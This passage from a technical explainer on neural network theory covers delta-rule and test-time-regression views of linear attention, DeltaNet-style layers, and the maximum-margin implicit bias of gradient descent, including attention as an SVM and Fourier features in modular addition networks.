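M ← M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

The slow weights compute a write strength β between 0 and 1 for each token. With β = 1, the first write gives M = (5, 0). The second key then returns 3 instead of the target value 1, so the rule writes −2 under that key, and M becomes (5, 0) − 2·(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, −1.6). The second key now returns 1, but the first returns 3.8 instead of 5, because the correction also changed the value stored under it. The delta rule therefore favours recent associations, and overlapping keys still interfere.

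The delta rule's clearest advantage is in replacing old values. If a text assigns 5 to a key and later assigns 1 to the same key, an additive memory returns 6 instead of 1 (for a key of length 1). Schlag and colleagues tested this with sequences of 40 pairs drawn from 20 keys, where the correct answer was the latest value for the key. The additive rule failed even though the memory had room for all 20 keys, and the delta rule learned the task better than any other rule they tried.

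They then trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles containing 103 million words. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Each attention head (one of several that work in parallel in a layer) had only 16 features in the small models and 32 in the medium ones. The small models processed 256 words at a time, and the medium ones processed 384.

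| Test perplexity | Small models | Medium models |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax transformer | 34.1 | 29.6 |
| Linear attention, additive rule | 38.3 | 33.0 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 35.5 | 31.5 |

The delta rule closed two thirds of the gap to softmax attention in the small models and a little under half in the medium ones. It made a much larger difference when the memory carried over from one stretch of text to the next. The additive model's perplexity then rose above 260, while the delta-rule model reached 29.4. Transformer-XL, a softmax model that carries over keys and values from earlier text, scored 65.5 with a memory of the same size. It reached 30.1 with about eight times as much memory and 25.5 with 48 times as much.

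### Memory as regression

In the example, the delta rule leaves an error of 1.2 on the first key, but the matrix (5, −2.5) returns both values exactly. It gives 5 for (1, 0) and 3 − 2 = 1 for (0.6, 0.8). This matrix is the *least-squares* solution, which minimises the total squared error over the stored pairs.

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, build a general theory from this observation. To memorise a set of pairs, they argue, is to find a function m that sends each key close to its value, which is a regression problem:

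minimise ½ Σᵢ γᵢ ‖vᵢ − m(kᵢ)‖²

The layer retrieves by applying m to the query. It solves a new regression as it reads each text, hence the name. A designer chooses the weights γᵢ, the class of functions allowed for m, and the minimisation method. Different choices produce most of the attention layers in current use.

| Layer | Weight of each pair | Function | Minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step from zero on all pairs together |
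| Linear attention with decay | Higher for recent pairs | Linear | The same |
| Delta-rule layer | Equal | Linear | One gradient step on each new pair |
| Least-squares layer | Equal | Linear | Exact solution |
| Softmax attention with normalised keys and queries | Higher for keys near the query | Constant around each query | Exact solution |

The comparison also explains why linear attention underperforms. If the keys span the whole key space, the least-squares solution is

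M = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) C⁻¹, where C = Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ

The factor in brackets is the matrix that linear attention stores. The matrix C describes how the coordinates of the keys vary together, and linear attention leaves out the inverse of C, as if C were the identity matrix. In the example, C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying (5.6, 0.8) by the inverse of C gives (5, −2.5), so leaving out the inverse accounts for the whole error.

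The delta rule recovers part of this correction without inverting a matrix. A second pass over the two pairs would bring the first answer from 3.8 to about 4.57, and further passes would bring it closer to 5, but the layer reads each pair only once. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) instead uses the curvature of the regression problem, which C describes, in the delta-rule update.

Wang and colleagues tested their explanation on a recall task with 64-dimensional keys. They gave each layer a short convolution, a small filter that combines neighbouring tokens, so it could use the previous token as the key and the current token as the value. Linear attention recalled 64 pairs perfectly at every sequence length they tried, but not 128. The least-squares layer recalled 128 as well. A 64-dimensional linear map cannot return 128 arbitrary values exactly, but the task requires only that the right token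 score highest. The limit of d orthogonal keys therefore applies to recall without crosstalk, and a better rule for writing to the memory can produce useful answers beyond that limit.

Least squares gives old and new data equal weight, so it adapts poorly when the data change. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fed sequences to layers with no trained parameters and changed the process that generated the data a quarter of the way through. The least-squares layer kept making large errors after the change. Softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys no longer resembled the queries. Linear attention did worst.

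### Softmax attention as a kernel smoother

A *kernel smoother* predicts by averaging the stored values, with more weight on those whose keys lie closer to the query. Softmax attention also computes a weighted average, but its weights come from dot products, and a long key can have a large dot product with a query that is far away. If all keys and queries have length 1, the difference disappears, because then

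‖k − q‖² = 2 − 2k · q

and the exponential of the dot product is a Gaussian function of distance, up to a constant factor that cancels in the average. Normalised softmax attention is therefore a kernel smoother exactly. Engineers had already adopted this normalisation, called query-key normalisation, because it stabilised the training of large models. Wang and colleagues offer the derivation as its theoretical justification. It does show what the normalised layer computes, but it does not by itself explain why training becomes more stable.

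A smoother usually returns a blend of the stored values. With the two pairs from the example and the query (1, 0), the scores are 1 and 0.6, the softmax weights are about 0.60 and 0.40, and the output is about 3.4. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the output to 4.93, and using the other key as the query then returns 1.07. A sharper softmax can therefore separate overlapping keys without computing C⁻¹, if the layer has kept each pair.

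Irie and Gershman also mention that softmax attention can be read as a modern Hopfield network, an interpretation they credit to Ramsauer and colleagues. A Hopfield network is an associative memory that retrieves a pattern by updating its state in steps that lower an energy function. With a suitable energy function, one such step is the softmax attention computation. Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of random patterns this kind of network can store grows exponentially with the patterns' dimension, whereas a linear memory can store at most d patterns without crosstalk. Their result concerns how many patterns the retrieval step can tell apart. The layer still has to hold every pattern, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

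### Delta-rule layers in current models

By 2026, some large language models used descendants of the delta-rule layer, now usually called DeltaNet. Qwen3.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, combines softmax attention with Gated DeltaNet layers. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a decay factor before each delta-rule write, while Kimi Delta Attention has a separate decay factor for each key coordinate (*KDA+*, 2026). Gated DeltaNet-2 also separates erasing from writing. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), one gate selects the key coordinates used to remove old content, and another selects the value coordinates to store.

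None of these changes enlarges the memory. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) derives the same asymptotic limit on recall for all layers with a matrix memory of fixed size, and attributes their differences to how efficiently they use that memory. A gap to softmax attention remains. In *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues trained models with 374 million parameters on 15 billion tokens and tested them on six tasks that require finding information in a text. DeltaNet averaged 17.3%, Gated DeltaNet 19.2% and Kimi Delta Attention 20.3%, compared with 28.3% for a standard transformer. However, Kimi Delta Attention had a higher average than the transformer on common-sense questions, which depend less on exact recall.

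Lee and colleagues also used test-time regression to design a new layer. It replaces the single linear function with several and selects among them based on the input and the layer's current prediction errors. Their best purely recurrent version averaged 20.6% on the recall tasks, barely above Kimi Delta Attention. A hybrid with one softmax layer for every three of the new layers reached 31.8%. The theory is evidently useful for designing layers, but in this comparison adding some softmax attention improved recall far more than using several linear functions did.

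Some recall failures have little to do with capacity. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained very small layers to recall 32 pairs and switched their components on and off one at a time. Adding a short convolution raised a Gated DeltaNet layer's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.98 without enlarging its memory. In a related layer, the delta-rule term raised accuracy from 0.39 to 0.65 without the convolution, but only from 0.96 to 0.99 with it. The size of these effects depended on the training settings. With a higher learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the convolution.

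Boesch and Wee then placed only 4 pairs at the start of a sequence and filled the space before the query with distracting tokens. Accuracy fell to 0.02, close to chance, even in the shortest sequences. When they retrained the same architecture while gradually increasing the distance between the pairs and the query, accuracy rose to 1.00. Training succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with this schedule, compared with 1 in 10 without it. The layer had enough capacity for the four pairs, but training had usually failed to find slow weights that kept them separate from the distractors. These are preliminary results from toy models, but they show that it can be a mistake to attribute poor recall to limited capacity alone.

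### Do the layers memorise key-value pairs?

*Test-time training* layers take the regression view furthest. Their fast weights are the weights of a small neural network f, which may have several layers. For each token, the layer takes gradient steps meant to bring f(k) closer to v, and it outputs f applied to the query. DeltaNet is the special case in which f is linear and the loss is the squared error. Designers have added momentum, normalisation and deeper inner networks to try to make memorisation more accurate.

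Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* that such layers do not memorise at all. They studied LaCT, a design that updates its fast weights in large chunks, and ViTTT, an image classifier. Taking more gradient steps per token improved the fit between keys and values but made the models worse at their tasks. Queries and keys in a LaCT image model had visibly different distributions, so the inner network was applied to inputs unlike those it had been fitted to. Replacing the queries with keys barely affected performance; in the LaCT language model, perplexity fell from 16.43 to 16.18.

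The most striking experiment reversed the inner gradient, so that every update worsened the fit between keys and values. After retraining from scratch with this change, the language model had a perplexity of 16.19, slightly better than before, and the image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, shows why this result is compatible with memory. The inner loss in these models is minus the dot product of v and f(k). For a linear f, a gradient step on this loss adds a multiple of vkᵀ. Reversing the gradient subtracts it, so the memory in the example above would hold (−5.6, −0.8) instead of (5.6, 0.8). If the slow weights that read the output also change sign, every answer stays the same. Hu proves a general version of this symmetry for inner networks whose last layer is linear and has no constant term. A model retrained with the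 reversed gradient can therefore store the same information.

The symmetry does not hold for the squared error, where the update depends on the current prediction. When Hu trained a small classifier with that loss, it reached 79.5% accuracy with ordinary gradient descent and 70.4% with gradient ascent.

Liu and colleagues offer linear attention as the alternative to memorisation. They prove that if the inner network ends in a linear layer without a bias term, its output has the form of linear attention, with the inner network's hidden features as keys and its error signals as values. But linear attention is itself an associative memory, by the identity Schlag and colleagues emphasised. Rewriting the layer as linear attention therefore changes which vectors count as the stored keys and values, but doesn't settle whether the layer uses them for recall. The experiments do undermine the assumption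 that a closer fit between the designer's keys and values makes a better layer.

The rewriting is useful in practice. If the early layers of the inner network also change while the model reads, it computes old keys with old features and the current query with new ones, much as the path kernel combines gradients from different moments of training. Liu and colleagues found that updating only the last layer improved the language model's perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. With the features fixed and one normalisation step removed, the model could process tokens in parallel. Reducing the layer to plain linear attention raised perplexity only to 16.80.

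Hu also intervened in two released language models built on TTT-Linear, which has a linear inner network and a squared-error loss computed after normalising the prediction. On about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*, the smaller model had a perplexity of 12.77. Freezing the fast weights raised it to 54.18, so the model depends heavily on updating them as it processes text. Removing the current prediction, the part of the update that corrects old associations, raised perplexity only to 13.15. The larger model behaved in the same way.

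Correction thus contributed little on this text. The test does not fully isolate the effect of correction, because the normalisation makes the remaining update depend on the memory too. Predicting a novel may also rarely require replacing an old value. This result does not contradict the larger gains Schlag and colleagues found, because they trained separate models with each rule, whereas Hu removed one term from models trained with it.

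Test-time-training layers can learn to recall key-value pairs when trained to do so. *GradMem* (2026) trained small models directly on key-value retrieval and found LaCT to be a strong baseline, though LaCT's results varied considerably between runs, especially with many pairs. It is harder to determine what such a layer stores after ordinary training on text.

### What the slow weights learn to write

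The identity fixes the form of the memory but not its contents. The slow weights determine the keys, values and queries, and how strongly each key-value pair is written. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes how LaCT learns these weights by backpropagating the error on the model's final task through the writes, so that what is written helps later predictions. Nothing in this process requires a key to stand for a word or a value for a fact about it, so two models with the same update rule can use their memories for quite different purposes.

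Experiments on hybrid models suggest that this happens. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, which uses Gated DeltaNet layers, and Falcon-H1-3B, which uses Mamba layers (a state-space design closely related to linear attention with decay). After a model had read a context, the experimenters deleted either the keys and values from its softmax attention or the state of its recurrent layers. Without the softmax keys and values, the models could no longer report the value for a given key, but they kept to the language, persona and tone that the context had set. Without the recurrent state, they lost those instructions but could still process nearby text. The recurrent state alone scored zero on exact retrieval, although models built only from such layers can recall at least some key-value pairs.

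The recurrent layers can still take part in retrieval without holding the answer. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traced a circuit in hybrid models in which the recurrent layers build the query from information in their fast-weight memory about what to look for, and a softmax layer then performs the lookup. The circuit appeared with both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers, and larger models spread the query-building over several blocks. A capacity theorem for the matrix M would not have revealed this role, which researchers found only by intervening in trained models.

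## The claim that training finds maximum-margin solutions

Training sets an attention layer's slow weights, which determine what its memory stores. A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and gradient descent reaches some of these solutions much more readily than others. Researchers call this tendency *implicit bias*, because no term in the loss function encodes it. In several settings, they have proved that gradient descent favours the solution with the largest margin. Where such a theorem applies, we can use the theory of support vector machines to predict which solution training approaches, and sometimes which features the network will learn.

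### From logistic regression to the SVM

The simplest case is logistic regression, which trains a linear classifier w · x with the loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score multiplied by the label. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if the classes are separable, the direction of w approaches that of the hard-margin SVM as training continues. This happens from any starting weights, although neither the margin nor the length of w appears in the loss.

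With two positive examples, (1, 1) and (3, 0), and a boundary through the origin, the SVM minimises ½‖w‖² subject to w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and 3w₁ ≥ 1. (A negative example at x has the same effect as a positive one at −x, so positive examples are enough.) The solution is w = (½, ½), which gives the two points scores of 1 and 1.5, so only (1, 1) is a support vector. Gradient descent from zero weights starts in a different direction. Its first step points along (1, 1) + (3, 0) = (4, 1), because both examples count equally and the second is longer.

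The direction changes because the loss has an exponential tail. For large scores, log(1 + e⁻ˢ) is close to e⁻ˢ, so each step adds a multiple of e⁻ˢx to w for every example x. Suppose the weights have reached c·(½, ½), which gives (1, 1) a score of c and (3, 0) a score of 1.5c. Per unit of length, (3, 0) then has e^(−c/2) times as much influence as (1, 1), which is 0.37 times at c = 2 and about 0.00005 times at c = 20. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so w keeps growing, and almost all the later growth is along (1, 1). In general, only the examples with the smallest scores still contribute late in training. The weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the form of an SVM solution.

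Soudry and colleagues describe the weights after t steps as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the SVM solution and, for almost every dataset, the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), late training consists of "increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction". The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains how this could account for generalisation. Many directions fit the training data and some of them do badly on new data, but gradient descent approaches the one with the largest margin, and standard bounds limit the error of large-margin classifiers. Like the earlier SVM bounds, these are only upper limits.

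The result depends on the training method as well as on the data. In experiments by Soudry and colleagues, momentum and random batches did not change the limiting direction, but Adam had not reached the SVM direction after two million passes over a small artificial dataset. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) gives a more general account, in which each method that takes the steepest step under some measure of length favours a large margin under that measure. Three such methods all classify a single positive example at (2, 1) correctly, but they move w in different directions. Ordinary gradient descent moves it along (2, 1), a method that uses only the signs of the gradient moves it along (1, 1), and one that changes only the most useful coordinate moves it along (1, 0).

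### Finite training time and weight decay

Training converges to the SVM direction very slowly. Because ŵ is multiplied by log t while the remainder stays roughly constant, the distance between the we
ights' direction and the SVM direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. In the example with (1, 1) and (3, 0), gradient flow on the exponential loss starts 31 degrees away from the SVM direction. The angle is about 7 degrees after 1,000 units of training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate), 4 degrees after a million units and 2 degrees after a trillion. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t, so a loss near zero does not imply that the weights are close to the SVM direction.

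Soudry and colleagues conclude that if the SVM misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss will eventually rise, because growing weights increase the probability assigned to the wrong answer. The number of mistakes may still be falling, so they recommend that engineers track the error rate as well as the loss. They showed the effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

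| Passes over the training data | 50 | 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The validation loss rises while the validation error falls. But nearly all of the improvement in accuracy came while the network was still misclassifying some training images. Between 2,000 and 4,000 passes, when only the margin could still improve on the training set, validation error fell by 0.02 percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that late growth in the margin matters much for accuracy.

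Most networks also train with *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. In ordinary gradient descent this amounts to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The weights then settle at a finite length, and Soudry and colleagues note that the result is generally not a maximum-margin solution. The size of the difference depends on λ. With the exponential loss and λ = 0.1, the weights in the two-point example settle at about (1.40, 0.95), 11 degrees from the SVM direction. With λ = 0.001 they settle at about (3.08, 2.80), 3 degrees away. As λ goes to zero, the penalised solution approaches the same direction as unpenalised training, so weak weight decay can still give a nearly maximal margin.

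### Networks with several layers

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the theory to deep networks. A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ for some fixed L. ReLU networks without constant terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling both weights in the two-layer network a·max(0, wx) multiplies its output by four.

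Lyu and Li study the *normalised margin*, the smallest correct-class score on the training set divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ, where θ stands for all the weights. For a linear classifier through the origin, this is the SVM's margin. In a deep network it is a different quantity, though for some ReLU networks it gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary.

Their theorem requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy, and a network that at some point classifies every training example correctly with a sufficiently low loss. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases and approaches the normalised margin itself. The theorem covers gradient flow on ReLU networks, but for gradient descent with finite steps it requires a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks.

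The extension has a weaker conclusion than the linear theorem. Lyu and Li prove that any direction the weights approach is a *KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point* of the margin problem, meaning a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. For a linear SVM, every KKT point is the optimum, but a deep network can have many KKT points, and some may have much smaller margins than the best. Soudry and colleagues add that even the largest margin may not determine which solution training finds, since a nonlinear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions and training presumably has further biases that select among them.

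In practice the margin can also be far from its limit. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits, an easy task, for 10,000 passes with a constant learning rate, and its normalised margin reached only about 0.00018. They then raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which drove the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than a double-precision number can represent. The margin rose to about 0.0012, nearly seven times as large. After the longer training, it took larger changes to an image to make the network misclassify it.

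### Attention as a support vector machine

Softmax attention is not homogeneous, because doubling the query and key matrices multiplies the scores inside the exponential by four. It therefore needs its own analysis. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) provided one in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, building on an earlier study of a simpler attention model. In their analysis, the SVM separates the tokens in a sequence that the layer should select from those it should ignore.

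Their main model is a single attention layer that classifies whole sequences. It receives tokens x₁ to x_T and a query token z, and gives token t the score xₜᵀWz, where W = KQᵀ is the product of the trained key and query matrices. The layer then averages the tokens, weighted by the softmax of their scores. A fixed vector v, the *prediction head*, turns the average into a number whose sign is the predicted class. Tarzanagh and colleagues train only the attention weights because a sufficiently flexible head could fit the training data by itself, which would reveal nothing about attention.

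Since the output is an average, its contribution to the correct label can never exceed that of the best single token. The *optimal* token in a sequence is the one for which v · xₜ, multiplied by the label, is largest. The loss is lowest when all the attention falls on that token. Softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so W has to grow without limit, just as w does in logistic regression. The exponential tail now comes from the softmax, and the theory even covers a loss that falls linearly. The corresponding SVM problem is

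minimise ‖W‖ subject to (x_best − xₜ)ᵀWz ≥ 1

for every non-optimal token t in every training sequence. In other words, the optimal token must beat every other token's score by at least 1, with W as small as possible.

Suppose one training sequence has the optimal token (2, 1), another token (0, 1) and the query (1, 0). The smallest suitable W has ½ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It gives the optimal token a score of 1 and the other token a score of 0. Multiplying W by 10 raises the difference to 10, and the optimal token then gets 99.995% of the attention. With more data, the solution is a weighted sum of outer products (x_best − xₜ)zᵀ, one for each competing token that lies exactly on the margin. This is the same form as Kohonen's memory, with the queries as keys and the differences between tokens as values. If the dimension of the tokens is at least the number of training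 sequences and at least T − 1, a solution exists for almost every dataset.

#### Why separate key and query matrices favour low rank

The meaning of "small" depends on which matrices training adjusts. If it adjusts W directly, the relevant size is the *Frobenius norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it adjusts K and Q separately, as in a real transformer, the relevant size is the *nuclear norm* of their product, the sum of the product's singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

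The difference arises because K and Q split each singular value between them. Half the sum of their squares is smallest when each contributes √s to a singular value s, which gives ½(s + s) = s. When W is adjusted directly, the same singular value adds s² to the squared Frobenius norm. For example, a solution with singular values 1 and 1 has a smaller Frobenius norm than one with 1.9 and 0, since 1² + 1² is less than 1.9² = 3.61, but a larger nuclear norm, since 1 + 1 is more than 1.9. Training with separate key and query matrices therefore favours low-rank solutions, which respond to only a few directions in their input.

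Tarzanagh and colleagues prove this for a *regularisation path*, the sequence of best solutions as the permitted size of the weights increases. They leave a full proof for gradient descent on K and Q as an open problem, although in their experiments it moved towards the predicted low-rank solution. Weight decay on K and Q penalises the nuclear norm of their product at any strength, at least for the best available solution, so the preference for low rank does not depend on reaching the SVM limit. That preference is therefore more likely to carry over to ordinary training than convergence to the SVM solution.

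#### Global and local convergence

Gradient descent does not always select the optimal tokens. Suppose the three tokens in a sequence would contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the correct label, and the layer initially attends mostly to the second. If the third token has the next highest attention score, the first token's softmax weight shrinks fastest as W grows, and so does its influence on the gradient. The gradient then depends mainly on the difference between the second and third tokens. Because the second contributes more, training further increases the attention it receives. The direction of W converges to an SVM solution that separates the second token from the others.

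Tarzanagh and colleagues call such a choice *locally optimal*. They prove that when training adjusts W directly, gradient descent converges to a locally optimal solution if the weights start large enough and close enough to that solution's direction. They prove convergence to the global solution under stricter conditions, including a first gradient step that favours every optimal token. They also conjecture that local solutions disappear when the tokens have enough dimensions.

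Simulations supported the conjecture. With five sequences of five random tokens each and 500 trials at each dimension, the share of runs that reached the global solution approached 100% as the dimension rose. When the global solution had a small margin, gradient descent tended to converge to a local one with a larger margin.

A nonlinear prediction head changes the result, because a mixture of tokens can then be better than any single token. For this case, Tarzanagh and colleagues propose splitting W into two parts. One part grows without limit along an SVM direction and suppresses the unwanted tokens. The other stays finite and sets the proportions in which the layer mixes the remaining tokens. In simulations with three sequences of four tokens, this formula had an average correlation above 0.99 with the trained weights in the higher-dimensional cases. An SVM that selected only one token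 per sequence matched them poorly. The researchers tested the formula only on runs with a clear gap between selected and suppressed tokens, excluding any with softmax weights between one in a million and one in a thousand. The formula matched the trained weights less closely when the layer selected more tokens.

#### Attention in trained language models

Tarzanagh and colleagues suggest viewing a multilayer transformer as a hierarchy of SVMs that select tokens. Their evidence comes from one layer and small sets of random vectors, and they list multiple heads, multiple layers and joint training of the prediction head as open problems. Measuring whether a language model's attention weights approach an SVM direction is harder than in the simulations, because one must first know which tokens the SVM should select. When the prediction head is linear and fixed, its weight vector v determines which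 tokens those are. In a language model, a token's usefulness depends on all the later layers, which change during training, as do the token vectors.

A language model will also probably stop well short of the limit. The same words can have several reasonable continuations, and making one ever more certain raises the loss whenever another occurs, so training no longer drives the weights to infinity as it does in a separable problem. An attention head that usefully mixes many tokens has no single token to separate, and the finite part of W then carries much of the information. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps, typically using weight decay and a variant of Adam. Adam did not reach the ordinary SVM direction even in Soudry and colleagues' two-dimensional example. Sharp attention in a trained model is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that the weights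 point in the SVM direction, because many other directions also put most of the attention on one token.

### Deriving Fourier features from the margin

The margin theory has had its most detailed success on a small arithmetic task. In addition modulo p, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. Researchers who took apart small networks trained on this task found that they represent numbers by waves. For a frequency k, the network in effect places each number a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It then scores each possible answer c by

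cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c is the correct sum. These *Fourier features* were unexpected, since nothing in the task mentions waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived them from the largest possible margin, without analysing the individual training steps.

Their network has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs, and no constant terms. For inputs a and b, its score for the answer c is

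Σᵢ (uᵢ[a] + vᵢ[b])² wᵢ[c]

where neuron i has a separate weight uᵢ[a] for each possible first number, vᵢ[b] for each second number and wᵢ[c] for each answer. Multiplying all the weights by 2 multiplies the score by 8, so the network is homogeneous with L = 3. The size of the weights is an unusual quantity called the L₂,₃ norm. To compute it, take the ordinary length of each neuron's weights, cube these lengths, add them up and take the cube root.

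Wei and colleagues proved that if training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the norm, the normalised margin of the best solution approaches the maximum as the penalty goes to zero. Morwani and colleagues build on this theorem and prove that, for a prime p > 2 and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, u, v and w in each active neuron of every maximum-margin network are cosine waves of the same frequency. They also prove that each of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

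#### How the proof works

The margin is the smallest lead that the correct answer has over a wrong one, across all pairs of inputs. Such a minimum is awkward to maximise, so the proof first replaces it with an average over all inputs and wrong answers. The average splits into separate contributions from each neuron. Written in terms of the neuron's frequencies, a contribution is proportional to

Σⱼ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j)

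where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u, and likewise for v and w. Each term is a product of three strengths, while the limit on the neuron's size applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron divides its budget equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each product falls to about 0.35 of its former value. The two together give 0.71, less than the 1 that a single frequency would give. A neuron therefore contributes most when it uses only one frequency.

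The second step combines such neurons so that the correct answer leads every wrong answer by the same amount on every input. The average lead then equals the smallest lead, and a network that maximises one also maximises the other. This step relies on the L₂,₃ norm, under which a network with a fixed norm can divide it among many neurons without lowering the average lead.

The best network uses all the frequencies because combining them increases the margin. For p = 71, a single cosine gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer cos(2π/71), or about 0.996. A network using that cosine alone would always be right, but by a margin of only 0.004. Averaging the cosines of all 35 frequencies still gives the correct answer a score of 1, but every wrong answer scores −1/70, so the margin grows to about 1.01.

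#### The match with trained networks

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 500 neurons on addition modulo 71 for 40,000 steps, with a small L₂,₃ penalty. The margin grows slowly, so they doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2. The margin approached the theoretical maximum, almost every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and the neurons were spread roughly evenly across all 35 frequencies. A ReLU network with ordinary weight decay came close to this pattern, with about 90% of a typical neuron's power in one frequency.

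The same method predicted the features of networks trained on other algebraic tasks. One was *sparse parity*, where the answer depends on whether the number of negative values among a few relevant inputs is even or odd. The theory predicts weights of equal magnitude on the relevant inputs and zero on the rest, and a trained network had this structure.

Morwani and colleagues show that a network can give correct answers without Fourier features. Their example works as a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair of inputs. It is always right, but its margin is smaller. For p = 71 the table needs 10,082 neurons, so the 500-neuron network could not have learned it. The theorem also assumes that training covers all p² pairs of inputs, so it explains why a network trained on the full addition table represents it with Fourier features, but not how a network trained on only part of the table gets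 the rest right.

Transformers, whose Fourier features prompted the analysis, provide a further test. The theorem predicts that all the frequencies appear, but transformers trained on modular addition use only a few, and which ones they use varies with the random seed. Transformers have softmax attention and train with a different norm, so this result does not refute the theorem, but it does limit the explanation. Maximising the margin accounts for neurons that specialise in single frequencies, but the choice of frequencies must depend on something else, such as the starting weights. A network that has settled in a local solution could behave this way, but then the maximum margin no longer predicts which features it has.

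### The order in which features appear

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, explain Fourier features by following training from the beginning. They study two-layer networks that start with very small weights and train on the squared error. The loss of such a network often falls like a staircase, with long plateaus between sudden drops. Their method approximates this by dividing the neurons into *dormant* ones, whose weights are still close to zero, and *active* ones, and then alternating between two steps:

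1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. Its growth rate depends on this match, which Kunin and colleagues call its *utility*. The plateau ends when the first neuron has grown large enough to affect the output.
2. The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

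The analysis of modular addition uses the same squaring network but a more general input. Each number a is encoded as a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by a places. This pattern is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a dormant neuron's utility is highest when the neuron aligns with the strongest wave. Once a group of neurons has learned that wave's frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the next strongest frequency becomes the one that maximizes utility. The network should therefore learn the frequencies in decreasing order of strength.

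In an experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the pattern contained three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and the simulated method closely matched the actual training. The estimated time for each frequency to appear is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so a wave half as strong takes about eight times as long, other things being equal.

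This account and the margin theory share the same core mathematics. The utility of a dormant neuron is again a sum of products of three frequency strengths, under a limit on the sum of their squares, so concentrating on one frequency is best. But the squared error reaches its minimum at finite weights, and training on it does not drive the weights towards an SVM direction. Fourier features can therefore arise without any tendency to maximise the margin, so finding them in a trained network is not in itself evidence of one. (Researchers have also recovered them from the eigenvectors of a network's tangent kernel.) More specific evidence would be a margin that approaches its theoretical maximum, as Morwani and colleagues measured.

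Kunin and colleagues have proved that the alternating method matches gradient flow, but only for a very simple class of linear networks and in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero. For modular addition, they assume that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once. They also note that real loss curves are not always visibly stepwise and that the method does not yet extend beyond two layers.

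The theory also only partly explains which frequencies the transformers learn. With the usual encoding, in which each number has its own input, all the waves in the pattern are equally strong, so the theory predicts no particular order. Small differences in the starting weights can then decide which frequency comes first, which would make the order vary with the seed. But every missing frequency adds to the squared error, so a large enough network trained on that loss should eventually learn them all. With cross-entropy, a few frequencies are enough to put the correct answer ahead, and larger weights can then bring the loss close to zero. A transformer trained with cross-entropy could therefore stop with the frequencies it happened to learn first, long before the slow growth of the margin could add the others.

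## When an equivalence explains and when it only restates

The margin theory makes predictions that experiments can contradict. It implies that a network for modular addition uses every frequency, whereas transformers, which don't meet the theory's conditions, use only a few. Domingos's theorem applies much more broadly, to every differentiable model that learns by gradient descent in small enough steps, whatever the data. Sceptics take this breadth as a sign that the theorem only restates the network in other symbols. Its defenders reply that a restatement is useful if it lets researchers compute or predict something they could not before.

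### Coefficients that can absorb anything

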